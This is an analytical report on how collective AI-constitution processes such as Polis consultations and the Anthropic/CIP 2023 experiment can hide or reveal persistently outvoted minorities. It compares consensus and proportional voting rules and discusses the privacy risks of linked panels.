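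This method has its own biases, because people who belong to an organisation may think differently from those who don't, and leaders who help with recruitment can influence who comes. The results also can't show that the community was outvoted, because nobody else took part. To find that out, organisers would have to ask the community and the general sample to vote on each other's rules.

### Following people from one round to the next

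A single round can't establish persistence, however large the sample. Suppose 20% of participants are on the losing side of most votes in each of two rounds. They could be the same people both times, or two groups with no members in common. If who lost were random in each round, only about 4% would lose most votes in both.

Only a record of the same people in both rounds can distinguish these cases. Asking new people the same questions can show that a demographic group keeps losing, but not that the same individuals do. In a later survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute repeated its 2022–23 questions about six uses of AI. Concern about using AI to assess welfare claims rose from 44% to 59%, but the two surveys had different respondents, so nobody can tell who changed their mind.

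Polis participants rarely come back. In the median consultation in Gelauff's data, 89% of participants took part in only one session. On average, 8.5% returned for a second, counting any gap of at least an hour as a new session. Half of those returned within 15 hours. They were still voting in the same consultation, so these figures are weak evidence of how many would join a new round months later. If 8.5% did, a losing bloc of 60 people would shrink to about five.

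The real figures may be somewhat higher, because Polis identifies people by a browser cookie and anyone who switches devices or clears their cookies is counted as a new participant. Gelauff suggests a more reliable login, which would also let organisers contact people again. Austria's 2022 climate assembly ran five Polis consultations that together drew more than 5,000 people, so a series is feasible. But a series helps with detection only if organisers can match participants from one consultation to the next.

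### What a linked panel would need

A panel designed to follow losing blocs could work as follows:

1. Recruit 1,500 people at random, including 300 members of a minority that the organisers have reason to worry about.
2. Every six months, ask everyone the same 30 questions. Make 25 of them new, covering at least ten subjects, and repeat the other five in every round as anchor questions.
3. After each round, record which rules the developer adopted and calculate each person's excess loss rate on the new questions.
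4. In each round, add some newcomers who haven't taken part before.

If a bloc's loss rate falls, the anchor questions show whether its members have changed their minds. These questions should be left out of the loss count after the first round, because counting them again would turn one disagreement into four losses. The newcomers show whether taking part repeatedly has changed how the original members answer.

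After four rounds, an analyst could count the people whose excess loss rate was in the top 10% every time. If only luck were involved, each person would have a one in 10,000 chance of this, so even five such people among 1,000 would be hard to explain as luck.

Drop-out is the biggest practical problem. If 80% of people return for each new round, about 154 of the 300 minority members will remain in the fourth, and if only 70% return, about 103 will. The organisers should therefore compare how often people who left and people who stayed were outvoted in the first round. They could also ask all participants whether they expect their side to win next time. If people who say no are more likely to leave, that would be direct evidence that expecting to lose keeps people out.

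Paying participants at the rate Rastogi and colleagues used would cost at most $135,000 over the four rounds, not counting recruitment and staff. An AI developer could afford that, but a community group probably couldn't.

### The risk of identifying a minority

The same records that reveal a persistently outvoted group can expose its members. Polis organisers often publish participants' votes, and the exported files list each vote with a participant number and the time. Anyone who knows when a colleague took part might find that colleague's row and read all their other votes. A linked panel adds more votes each round, along with personal traits such as religion or disability, which makes people easier to identify. Saakyan and colleagues warn that collecting more data about raters increases this risk, and that people could use the data to stereotype groups.

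Removing names doesn't always protect the privacy of people in small groups. If all ten members of a religious minority voted against a rule, publishing the group's result reveals how each of them voted. The danger is greatest where a minority already faces hostility. Members who fear exposure may refuse to take part, which would make the sample less representative.

Organisers can reduce the risk by having a separate body hold the key that links names to votes, letting people decline to state sensitive traits, and giving outside researchers supervised access instead of a public download. They can also refuse to publish results for small groups, but a minimum group size of 20 would hide the ten members of a 1% group. As a compromise, they can publish such a group's average loss rate over several rounds, without its votes on each rule, if its members agree. Readers would then know that the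 group keeps losing, but they couldn't judge from the published figures whether its demands were reasonable.

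## How the rule for choosing principles hides or exposes losers

After voting closes, the organisers of a collective constitution use a rule to choose principles, and different rules can produce very different lists from the same votes. The choice of rule therefore partly decides who loses. It also affects what outsiders can find out, because organisers may publish only the scores used to make the selection.

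The most obvious rule is to adopt the statements with the most approvals. With a fixed 51% majority, as in the earlier case, this rule can leave the other 49% with none of the statements they approved.

*Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) compares two rules for selecting ten comments from a pool of 2,135, using votes from two Reddit forums, r/politics and r/Conservative. When the ten most approved comments were selected, about 60% of voters approved of at least seven, while about 25% approved of at most one. A rule that aims for proportional representation reduced the share who approved of at most one to less than 10%. The two forums are at opposite ends of American politics, so most consultations would probably show a smaller difference.

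### Group-aware consensus

Huang and colleagues selected principles by group-aware consensus (GAC), a score that comes from Polis. It multiplies together the estimated agreement rates of all the opinion groups:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group 1, *s*) × P(agree | group 2, *s*) × …

A score of 1 means that everyone in every group agrees with statement *s*, and 0 means that nobody in at least one group does. Huang and colleagues say the score helps protect against the "tyranny of the majority", and it can be very effective. If 95% of participants form one group and all agree with the statement, while only 10% of the other group agree, overall support is 95.5% but the score is 0.10.

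However, this only protects people whom the clustering algorithm has put in a group of their own. Suppose a tenth of all participants reject a rule outright, and the algorithm has put them in the larger of two groups:

| | Share of all participants | Agree with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dissenters in group A | 10% | 0% |
| Rest of group A | 60% | 95% |
| **Group A as a whole** | 70% | 81% |
| **Group B** | 30% | 90% |

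The score is 0.814 × 0.90, or 0.733. That is above the 0.723 cut-off in Anthropic's 2023 experiment, so this rule would have entered the constitution. If the dissenters had formed a third group, the score would have been about zero.

The result also depends on which group the dissenters are in. If the same number of dissenters belonged to group B, its agreement rate would be 60%. With group A at 95%, the score would be 0.57 and the rule would fail, although overall support would be about 84%. If everyone else were in favour, 19% of all participants could reject a rule without blocking it if they were all in group A, but just over 8% of all participants would be enough to block it if they were all in group B.

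The same tenth of participants could dissent from every principle in the constitution, and anyone who saw only the two groups' agreement rates would think both groups broadly supported the whole document.

A consensus rule makes persistently outvoted people easier to find if the organisers publish the vote matrix, because few votes on the adopted principles are on the losing side. Suppose that 10% of voters reject each adopted principle and that each person votes on 20 of them. If the dissenters were a random tenth of voters each time, a person would have about a one in 140,000 chance of being outvoted on ten or more principles. Even a handful of people with that record would be worth investigating.

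Scores also shrink as the number of groups grows, even if every group likes the rule equally:

| Opinion groups | Score if 90% of every group agrees | Agreement each group needs for a score of 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 94% |

A rule with 90% support in every group would therefore pass with three groups and fail with four. The number of groups is somewhat arbitrary, since Polis can report two to five and, as Gelauff found, nobody can reproduce its exported groups from the voting data.

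Huang and colleagues partly avoided this problem because they didn't fix the cut-off in advance. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The score at that point was 0.723. With more groups, the cut-off would have fallen too. But the ranking would have changed, because splitting a group hurts statements with uneven support inside that group.

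Group-aware consensus lets a recognised minority block rules but not get its own adopted. If 95% of group B wants a rule and 40% of group A does, the score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 and the rule fails. A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does, so a rule that matters only to deaf users could fail because most other people had no opinion. An analyst who counts only principles adopted over a group's objections will miss the rules that a group wanted but didn't get.

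### Averaging people's preferences

Some systems combine people's preferences before any particular question comes up. In the Moral Machine project, millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed estimating from these answers how much weight each person gives to features such as the number of people saved, then averaging everyone's weights and having the car apply the result.

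*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines what this does to a minority. Its model has two groups, and everyone within a group has the same preferences. Each group's weights form an arrow of length 1, and the angle between the arrows, θ, determines how often the groups disagree. The groups disagree on half of all cases at 90 degrees and on all cases at 180 degrees.

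The average arrow points somewhere between the two. If the minority's share of the population is *α* and the average arrow lies at an angle φ from the majority's arrow, then

tan φ = *α* sin θ ÷ (1 − *α* + *α* cos θ)

and the minority wins a fraction φ ÷ θ of the disputes. The table applies this to three sizes of minority.

| Cases on which the groups disagree | Disputes won by a 10% minority | Disputes won by a 30% minority | Disputes won by a 40% minority |
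|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 9% | 28% | 39% |
| Half | 7% | 26% | 37% |
| Two thirds | 5% | 21% | 34% |
| Five sixths | 2% | 13% | 26% |
| All | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than its share of disputes, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. When the arrows point in nearly opposite directions, the minority's arrow mostly cancels out part of the majority's and barely changes the direction of the average.

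The result is worse if people report their preferences strategically. Feffer and colleagues prove that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate its preferences just enough to make the average match its true preferences. In any stable outcome, where neither group would gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. No stable outcome exists when the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed.

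Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to exaggerate in this model, but the majority then wins every dispute, even if everyone is honest. The paper also considers picking one participant at random and using that person's preferences. A 30% minority would then win 30% of disputes on average, and nobody would have a reason to lie. But if a developer made a single draw and trained a model on the result, one side would win every dispute for as long as the model was in use, and the minority would have a 70% chance of being the side that lost.

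*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative, the angular mean. It minimises the squared angles to everyone's arrows, whereas the ordinary average minimises the squared straight-line distances. With two groups that are not exact opposites, the result lies at an angle of *α*θ from the majority, where *α* is the minority's share and θ is the angle between the groups, so a 30% minority wins exactly 30% of disputes.

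Baharav and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups, each group will agree with the resulting decisions at least as often, on average, as its share of the population. The proof assumes that cases are spread evenly in every direction. The guarantee also counts cases on which nobody disagreed, so a 30% minority that agrees with the majority half of the time could lose every dispute and still agree with more than 30% of decisions.

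Researchers tested the angular mean on three real datasets, including the Moral Machine. People's preferences in the original data were so similar that every method easily passed the test for proportionality. The methods' results differed only after the researchers selected subsets with more disagreement, where the angular mean was substantially more proportional than the ordinary average. A voting rule that could adjust its decisions from one batch of cases to the next did even better.

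If a method estimates a separate set of weights for each person, an analyst can simulate everyone's votes on thousands of cases, with none missing, and calculate how often each person would lose. Errors in the estimated weights would carry over into these loss rates. Baharav and colleagues note that the usual way of training language models pools everyone's ratings and fits one model to them. An analyst can't tell from that model alone who lost.

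### What a cohesive minority can claim

Proportional entitlement means that a group with a common view should decide a share of the questions roughly equal to its share of the votes. Researchers have turned this idea into several precise requirements.

The best-known proportionality guarantee is justified representation. Suppose *n* people vote and the organisers select *k* principles. If at least *n* ÷ *k* people all approve the same statement, at least one of those people must approve something on the final list. With 1,000 participants and 20 principles, the guarantee applies to any group of 50 or more people who all approve the same statement.

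The requirement to satisfy one person out of 50 is stricter than it may sound, because it applies to every possible set of people. If 490 people approve the same statement and only one of them approves anything selected, the other 489 still form a group large enough to object. The list meets the requirement only if fewer than 50 of the 490 approve none of the selected statements.

Extended justified representation gives larger groups a stronger guarantee. If *n* participants choose *k* principles, any group of at least 2*n* ÷ *k* people who all approve the same two statements must include someone who approves at least two of the chosen principles. A group of at least 3*n* ÷ *k* people who all approve the same three statements must include someone who approves at least three, and so on. Chandak and colleagues adapt this to a series of separate decisions. If 20% of participants agree with each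 other on 20 of 40 questions, one or more of them must be happy with at least four of the decisions, because four is 20% of 20.

Proportional approval voting meets the extended requirement. Each person gives a list 1 point for the first principle on it that they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the list with the most points wins. Suppose there are ten places, 51 people approve one set of principles, and 49 approve another. If the list has five principles from each set, replacing one of the minority's with a sixth for the majority would add 51 ÷ 6 = 8.5 points and remove 49 ÷ 5 = 9.8, so the list stays at five each.

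This rule needs all the votes before it can select any statements, which is no problem for a collective constitution. Finding the best list can take too long when there are many statements, but faster approximate versions give the same guarantee.

Chandak and colleagues also tested proportional rules on the Moral Machine data. They trained a model of each country's judgments and had the models vote on new dilemmas. When the countries' preferences differed enough to matter, voting produced a more equal result than a single model trained on answers from every country. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* applied justified representation to rankings of online comments and found that this brought in more diverse viewpoints.

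### Finding losers without clustering

An organiser can also use justified representation to check a list that some other rule produced:

1. Take a statement that didn't make the list.
2. Find everyone who approved it but approved nothing on the list.
3. If there are at least *n* ÷ *k* such people, they are a group that the list fails to represent.
4. Repeat this for every other statement left out.

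This method identifies the people affected without requiring a map of opinion or a choice about the number of groups. With 1,000 participants and 40 principles, it can find a group of 25, which k-means would probably merge into a larger group. The members don't have to vote alike on everything, as long as they share one view that the list omits.

One popular principle can hide people's losses on the others from the basic test. In the invented matrix from earlier, the majority adopted rules 1, 4 and 5. Fay and Gus each lost four votes out of five, but Fay approved rule 5, which asks the chatbot to admit uncertainty openly. Only Gus approved none of the adopted rules, and a violation would require three such people. If nearly everyone approves a rule such as "The AI should be honest", adopting it makes the basic test almost impossible to fail.

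Halpern and colleagues ran into the same problem in their Polis data and removed every statement that more than 60% of participants approved before running their experiments. An organiser could do the same and test only the contested part of a constitution.

A more sensitive check uses the points in proportional approval voting. For each statement left out, the organiser calculates 1 ÷ (1 + the number of selected principles the person approves) for each of its supporters, adds the results and divides the total by *n*. If every omitted statement scores below 1 ÷ *k*, the list definitely meets the extended requirement. A score of 1 ÷ *k* or more is a warning but doesn't prove a violation.

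In a process with 1,000 participants and 40 selected principles, a bloc of 60 people might be the only supporters of an omitted rule. With a warning level of 0.025, the check flags the omitted rule if the bloc approves nothing on the list, because the rule scores 0.06. If each member approves the same two selected principles, the score falls to 0.02 and the check does not flag it.

In that second case, the members might have voted against all of the other 38 principles, for a loss rate of 95% on the adopted rules. But 6% of 40 principles is 2.4, so under the proportional standard they have received their share. The test detects groups that get less than their proportional share, but a small group can get its full share and still lose almost every time. An organiser looking for persistently outvoted groups also needs to calculate loss rates.

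### When most of the votes are missing

These checks also assume that everyone voted on every statement. If each person votes on a random 34 of 275 statements, they will see only about five of 40 selected principles. Someone who appears to approve nothing on the list may not have seen the principles they would like.

Halpern and colleagues asked how many participants an organiser would need if each could vote on only a few statements. Fixed questioning, where the organiser decides in advance what everyone will see, can fail even in a simple case where the list has two places, half of the participants approve only statement 1, and the other half approve only statements 2 and 3.

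All three statements have 50% support, so approval rates can't distinguish them. A fair list has to include statement 1, since otherwise half of the participants get no statement they approve. The organiser can identify it only by finding people who voted on at least two of the three and checking which statements the same people approve. If no such people exist, the organiser can only choose two statements at random and will leave out statement 1 a third of the time.

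In the exercise that Huang and colleagues ran, about 15 people would be expected to have answered any given pair of statements, which would probably be enough to solve this puzzle. Halpern and colleagues construct a harder puzzle with seven statements and six places. Every statement has the same support and every pair has the same overlap, so the organiser needs people who answered the same three statements. On average, fewer than two of the 1,002 participants in Huang's exercise would have answered any given three.

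For long enough lists, the number of participants required in the worst case provably grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements, so no consultation could recruit enough people.

Adaptive questioning avoids this by using earlier votes to decide what to ask next:

1. Start with any provisional list of principles.
2. Show new participants the whole list together with some statements that are not on it.
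3. Estimate how many points each of those other statements would add under proportional approval voting. People who approve little on the list count for most here.
4. Add the best statement, remove the least useful one, and repeat until no addition would help much.

The number of participants this requires grows only slightly faster than the number of statements, but it rises steeply with the length of the list, so the guarantee is far from practical. For 275 statements, ten principles and 34 votes per person, the paper's formula requires about 390 billion participants to guarantee a 95% chance of success. The guarantee also requires each person to vote on more statements than there are principles on the list, so 34 votes each wouldn't be enough for a list of 40 principles.

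The case for using the method therefore depends on experiments. Halpern and colleagues ran simulations on 13 Polis datasets, with 87 to 1,000 voters casting 20 votes each, and selected lists of five, seven and ten statements. The basic adaptive method often failed to reach the level that would prove extended justified representation. An improved version, which reused old votes and showed promising statements to more people, reached that level in 83% of cases and at least three quarters of it in every case. Selecting the most approved statements fell short of the level in 38% of cases, even with access to every vote.

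These results probably make the adaptive method look somewhat better than it is. The original datasets had many missing votes, which the researchers filled in with predictions so that the simulated participants could answer any question. Predicted votes tend to be more regular than real ones and can misrepresent small groups.

*Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* finds a similar advantage for the simpler goal of selecting statements so that as many people as possible approve at least one. With fixed questioning, the number of votes needed to get close to the best result a fast method can guarantee grows with the square of the number of statements. With adaptive questioning, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of statements. The paper's methods can also enforce quotas, such as a minimum number of statements on a particular subject.

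To use adaptive questioning on Polis, organisers would need some control over routing and probably a deadline for new statements, since late ones might not get enough votes. To interpret loss rates afterwards, they would need a separate baseline for each participant, because the software would have used earlier votes to choose which statements people saw.

### Whether people feel better represented

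A mathematically proportional list is of limited use if participants don't recognise their views in it. Venkat (2024) tested this in an MIT thesis, *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, using a randomised controlled trial with a nationally representative sample. He compared Polis's clustering summary with two alternatives. One, from social choice theory (the mathematical study of voting), aimed to portray all perspectives. The other, from argumentation theory, aimed to avoid contradictions within a perspective.

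Participants rated how well the summaries represented their concerns, and the social-choice summary consistently scored higher than the Polis one. This is good evidence that ordinary people notice the theoretical advantage. But participants were rating summaries of a discussion, and people might react differently to rules that a chatbot will follow. A small minority could also have rated the social-choice summary lower, even though it scored higher overall.

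*Generative Social Choice* (2023) reports similarly encouraging results for a method that condenses free-form opinions into a proportional list of five statements. In a trial on abortion policy with 100 US residents, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. But with five statements, a group normally needs 20% of participants to be entitled to one. The other 16 people could all have shared the same view, and the list could have left it out without violating justified representation.

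### Principles that contradict each other

The main objection to proportional selection is that it can put conflicting principles into one constitution. In the invented matrix, the majority wants the chatbot to leave religion out of health advice unless the user raises it, while Fay and Gus want it to mention religious objections to a treatment. A summary of public opinion should probably include both views, but a model trained on both would have no clear instruction when a user asks about blood transfusions without mentioning religion.

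*Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (2024) addresses part of this problem by using voting rules and a formal record of which arguments conflict to pick consistent points of view that represent the voters. This can stop one side's statements from contradicting each other, but two points of view can still be incompatible, and a constitution has to specify which one the model follows.

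Chandak and colleagues' approach avoids direct contradictions because each question gets only one answer. The majority might decide how the chatbot treats religion in health advice, while the minority decides whether it tells parents what their child has asked. This works only if the organisers recognise when two statements are rival answers to the same question, and if the answers to different questions are compatible.

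When principles are not compatible, a proportional result may be impossible. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro, 2024) gives an example with two voters and two proposals, exactly one of which must pass. Each voter supports a different proposal and opposes the other. Each is half of the electorate, and so is entitled to get their way on one of the two proposals. But whichever proposal passes, one voter gets their way on both and the other on neither.

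Chingoma and colleagues respond by narrowing which complaints count. A group must identify decisions that it lost and that its members agree on, and reversing those decisions must leave a permissible result. The group must also be large enough to be entitled to that many decisions. In the example, the loser can get a permissible result only by reversing both decisions, but one voter out of two is entitled to only one, so the complaint fails. For some types of constraint, they show that known voting rules can approximately satisfy the narrower standard.

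Proportional selection also means adopting some principles that most people reject. In a constitution of 40 principles, a united bloc of 10% could claim four, even if everyone else opposed them and they would harm other people. A developer could reasonably refuse to train a model on such principles. It could instead select principles by consensus and run the proportionality check on the result. The check would identify the people left out without committing the developer to adopt what they wanted.

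## What collective constitutions and online consultations found

The best-documented collective constitution comes from a 2023 experiment that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a group that aims to bring public input into technology. This experiment, with 1,002 participants and 275 statements, is the example used so far in this report. Anthropic published the votes, so outsiders can look for outvoted groups themselves.

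### How Anthropic and CIP ran the experiment

A survey company recruited participants to match US adults on age, gender, income and geography, but not race. To be invited, people had to report that they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Huang and colleagues added this screen because the pilots had attracted spam and off-topic statements. They expected little bias from it because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023.

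But hearing of ChatGPT is a much lower bar than recently reading and talking about AI. The screen probably removed many people who avoid AI or have no interest in it, and any objections they had to the rules would not appear in the vote matrix.

Voting began in July 2023. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement and, according to the instructions, could finish after 40. They submitted 1,127 statements, which CIP alone moderated, leaving 275. They also cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 votes each, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people would average 38. An average of 34 would fit about 1,125 people, which may be the number before the team removed invalid participants. Alternatively, someone may have divided by the number of statements by mistake.

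After the team selected 95 ideas, three people independently merged duplicates and settled their differences by discussion. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the resulting 75 principles. About half of the concepts overlap with the company's own constitution, but the public's version puts more emphasis on objectivity and access for people with disabilities.

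The team trained two small models that differed only in their constitution. The model that used the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, and the two performed about equally well on language and maths. CIP called the experiment a success. The tests didn't measure whether the people who had lost votes were happy with the model.

An adopted principle can also have effects voters didn't foresee. One principle favours the "least scary" response. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused, while the other model wrote one. Some people who agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary may have been thinking of threats, not horror fiction.

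### How much people agreed

Huang and colleagues concluded that participants largely agreed about how chatbots should behave. The median group-aware consensus score across the statements was 0.70, which corresponds to about 84% agreement in each of two groups. They also calculated a polarisation index for each statement:

polarisation index = 1 − |share agreeing − share disagreeing|

The index is 0 if everyone takes the same side and 1 if the two sides are equal. The median was 0.25, which is the score of a statement when 85% of people agree, 10% disagree and 5% pass. A second version of the index, which is lower when many people pass, had a median of 0.23.

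Both measures describe one statement at a time, so they can't show whether the same people disagreed each time. Huang and colleagues suggest that low polarisation reduces the risk that subgroups will reject the principles because they feel unrepresented. That may be true of large subgroups, but the paper reports no loss rates for individuals or groups, so it can't rule out that a small bloc lost repeatedly.

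The vote counts limit how big such a bloc could be. A table on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, lists the agrees, disagrees and passes for each statement. For the adopted statements in its first 100 rows, about 6% of the people who took a side disagreed, on average. If everyone voted on a similar mix of adopted statements, no more than about 12% of participants could have disagreed with at least half of those they voted on. A larger group would have pushed the average above 6%.

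The paper's interpretation holds for most participants. But 12% of the sample is 120 people, and almost nobody would have such a record if votes on different statements were unrelated. The published averages are consistent with anything from no losing bloc to one of 120 people.

Some of the agreement may also have been shallow. Of the 953 people who voted on whether the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, 59% agreed. Of the 131 who voted on whether it should put individual liberty above collective welfare, 57% agreed. This suggests that people tend to agree with whatever principle they see, though it doesn't prove that anyone contradicted themselves, because mostly different people answered the two questions. Someone who agrees out of politeness won't be counted as outvoted.

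Agreement also depended on wording. About 73% of voters wanted the AI to protect free speech and not engage in censorship, even when confronted with harmful content, but only 40% agreed that the AI shouldn't be censored at all. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a general principle but disagree about how to carry it out.

### Two opinion groups that barely differed

Polis divided the participants into two opinion groups. Huang and colleagues show 708 people in one and 386 in the other, a total of 1,094, which is more than the 1,002 in the sample. In an earlier blog post, they explain that their picture of the groups used the raw data, before they removed invalid participants and comments.

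The Hugging Face table gives each group's agreement rate, which implies minimum sizes for the groups after data cleaning. On the statement that the AI shouldn't be censored at all, 391 of 980 voters agreed, including 40.625% of one group and 38.7097% of the other. Only a split of 608 and 372 voters fits these figures, so the groups had at least that many members.

The table below shows the votes on five contested statements. None of them entered the constitution.

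| The AI should … | Agree | Disagree | Pass | Larger group agreeing | Smaller group agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the needs of marginalised communities | 512 | 247 | 167 | 53% | 59% |
| Rectify historical injustices and systemic biases | 548 | 267 | 124 | 57% | 61% |
| Put the common good above individual preferences or rights | 562 | 252 | 139 | 57% | 62% |
| Put individual liberty above collective welfare | 75 | 32 | 24 | 56% | 58% |
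| Not be censored at all | 391 | 483 | 106 | 41% | 39% |

Huang and colleagues cite the third and fourth statements as examples that failed for lack of consensus across the opinion groups. According to these figures, the two groups supported each statement at similar rates, and both statements failed because too few people in each group supported them.

The groups were just as similar elsewhere. Across the table's first 100 statements, their agreement rates differed by a median of 3.6 percentage points, roughly what dividing the participants at random would produce. On every one of those statements, both groups' agreement rates were on the same side of 50%.

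This is odd, because k-means is supposed to separate people who vote differently. Nearly everyone voted on four of the five statements in the table, so those votes should have strongly influenced the map. Polis also prioritizes statements that separate people on the map, which may be why these four reached so many participants. And Huang and colleagues published examples of statements that distinguished the groups in the raw data.

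The table gives no source for its group labels, and a copying error is possible. But the labels appear to be the ones the team used to select principles, because multiplying the two agreement rates almost perfectly separates the statements near the 0.723 cut-off that became principles from those that didn't. A statement that the AI should admit it lacks definite answers scores 0.725 and became a principle. "The AI should know and respect all religions" scores 0.722 and has no principle of its own, although another principle mentions accepting people of different religions. Only 10 of the 138 people who voted on it disagreed, but another 11 passed, and passes also lower a statement's score.

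Perhaps the groups differed mainly on later statements, or the labels were assigned to the wrong participants during data cleaning. Anyone with the vote file could check both explanations.

Group-aware consensus protects a minority only if that minority has its own group. If the two groups agree at the same rate, the 0.723 cut-off requires about 85% agreement overall, regardless of who the other 15% are.

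### Who lost on the contested statements

An 85% requirement still has a large effect on who loses. Most people who took a side on each of the first three statements in the table agreed with it, but the constitution left all three out. The three statements received 1,622 agree votes and 766 disagree votes in total, so leaving them out went against more than twice as many votes as it matched.

A person who opposed having the AI help marginalised communities, correct past injustices or favour the common good would look like a persistent loser if an analyst counted a loss whenever someone voted with the minority. But that person got the outcome they wanted all three times, and the people who supported these aims lost.

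The same minority did less well on other subjects. The statement that AI should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion failed because of low overall support. So did the statement that the AI shouldn't be censored at all, with 391 people in favour and 483 against. Someone who opposed the first three statements and supported these two would have been on the winning side three times out of five.

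Even these outcomes don't settle how the model behaves, because Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between the principles they adopted. A person could win the votes on both honesty and kindness and still dislike how the model chooses between them.

### Whether the process was majority rule

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges, who start from rules and earlier cases but must weigh competing values when those don't settle a dispute. He asks how to keep such powerful decision-makers consistent with democracy in unforeseen situations, and whose values should guide them. If the comparison holds, a vote on general principles determines only part of what people will experience, because the model decides the rest case by case.

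A collective constitution could impose the majority's values. Huang and colleagues chose group-aware consensus to help prevent this, and the contested statements suggest that it partly worked, since a simple majority was not enough to get a rule adopted. For example, 512 people supported prioritising marginalised communities, but the 247 who opposed it blocked it.

If the effective requirement was 85% agreement, the same tenth of participants could have opposed every principle without blocking any. The process was therefore closer to supermajority rule, which protects large minorities against unwanted rules but does little for small ones.

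Another possible remedy, suggested in CIP's post, is for communities to train models suited to their own culture and circumstances. A group that loses a national vote could then be the majority in one of these communities. This would help only if the group could afford to train a model or a developer offered it one, and if its members could use that model instead of the general one.

### How an analyst could reanalyse the votes

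Anthropic published the votes from before and after cleaning, along with anonymised demographic data. The Computational Democracy Project's *Export* explains that a Polis export has a row for each participant, including a numeric ID, an opinion group and the number of votes cast. An analyst could look for a losing bloc in five steps:

1. Start with the cleaned votes, remove the automatic agreements that Polis records for authors, and check that the group labels match how people voted.
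2. Mark each statement as adopted or left out, then merge the ones that ask the same question. Huang and colleagues' list of the duplicates they combined is a useful starting point.
3. Calculate each person's excess loss rate by actual outcomes, and again by whether they voted with the minority.
4. Find the people who took a side on all four contested statements that nearly everyone saw, and count how many were in the minority every time.
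5. Check whether those people also lost unusually often on the other statements they voted on.

The fourth step avoids the usual problem that two participants have answered very few of the same statements. The four statements received between 926 and 980 votes each, counting passes, so at least 792 of the 1,002 participants must have voted on all four. For a typical pair of statements, only about 15 people would be expected to have answered both.

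If votes on the four statements were unrelated, about 1.5% of those who took a side on all of them would have been in the minority every time. A much higher share would be evidence of a bloc that opposes both censorship and rules that favour particular groups or the collective. But two of the statements concern social justice and overlap heavily. Counting them as one question raises the share expected by chance to about 4.5%.

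Each person also cast about 30 other votes, on subjects from privacy to giving medical advice, and these are therefore essential for telling whether the people who lost on the four contested statements are a losing bloc. If they lost no more often than expected on the other statements, they disagreed with the majority about one political question. They would be a losing bloc if they kept losing on unrelated subjects, though a single session couldn't show that they lose persistently.

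Huang and colleagues chose not to break the votes down by demographic group because they were concerned about privacy and didn't want to claim that participants spoke for particular groups. They acknowledged that such an analysis could help make sure marginalised people were represented. Their concerns are reasonable, but they don't apply to a chart of how often each anonymous participant was outvoted, which would need no demographic data and would show whether there was a group of people who were outvoted especially often.

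### OpenAI's pilot with CIP

OpenAI also began experimenting with public input in 2023. It offered grants for democratic ways of governing AI behaviour and ran a pilot with CIP in June. Andresen (2023), in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, reports that the pilot surveyed the US public to produce a list of AI risks in order of priority. It used wiki surveys, in which participants can add items for others to vote on. The organisers wanted the list to inform how companies test models and decide whether to release them.

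When participants rank risks, a group can lose out even though no one adopts a rule over its objections. A risk that matters enormously to a few people can finish near the bottom because most others have never thought about it. For example, if deaf people make up 5% of participants and all put inaccessible voice systems first, the issue could still rank below dozens of risks that everyone considers moderately important.

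To find an outvoted group, an analyst would need to compare each participant's choices with the final list. Andresen's article gives no sample size, subgroup results or individual votes. Divya Siddarth, one of CIP's founders, told the audience at an OpenAI event that participants had engaged in a nuanced way, which is encouraging but doesn't show whose priorities lost out.

The pilot also relied heavily on experts. Siddarth thought organisers couldn't simply ask the public to design tests for AI models, so experts would have to turn people's concerns into tests. A group's highly ranked concern could still be dropped at that stage if the experts found it impractical to test.

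### Collective dialogues on Remesh

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) argue that people often disagree about a rule because they predict different effects, even though they want the same result. For example, two people might both want a chatbot to keep a suicidal user alive but disagree about whether it should keep talking to them or send them to a helpline. The researchers therefore asked the public to vote on objectives and mental health experts to write the rules.

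They also criticise principles such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities", one of the 75 in Anthropic's public constitution. In practice, what counts as a good quality depends on the model that grades the responses, so a public vote on such a principle may settle very little.

The process covered three types of mental health conversation: requests for information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. It had four stages:

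1. About 300 Americans took part in a collective dialogue on Remesh, and GPT-4 turned the statements with the broadest support into draft objectives.
2. Seven mental health experts revised the drafts.
3. Another group of about 300 people voted on the revised objectives.
4. The researchers kept objectives that had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every population segment.

Each final set contained 15 to 21 objectives, made up of good outcomes, bad outcomes and values. Overall support for the sets ranged from 96% to 98%.

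Unlike Huang and colleagues, Konya and colleagues broke the results down by age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, political party, income, use of AI and excitement about AI. The lowest support in any segment was between 92% and 96%, depending on the set. Requiring support in every segment protects the groups the researchers chose to measure, without relying on a clustering algorithm to find them.

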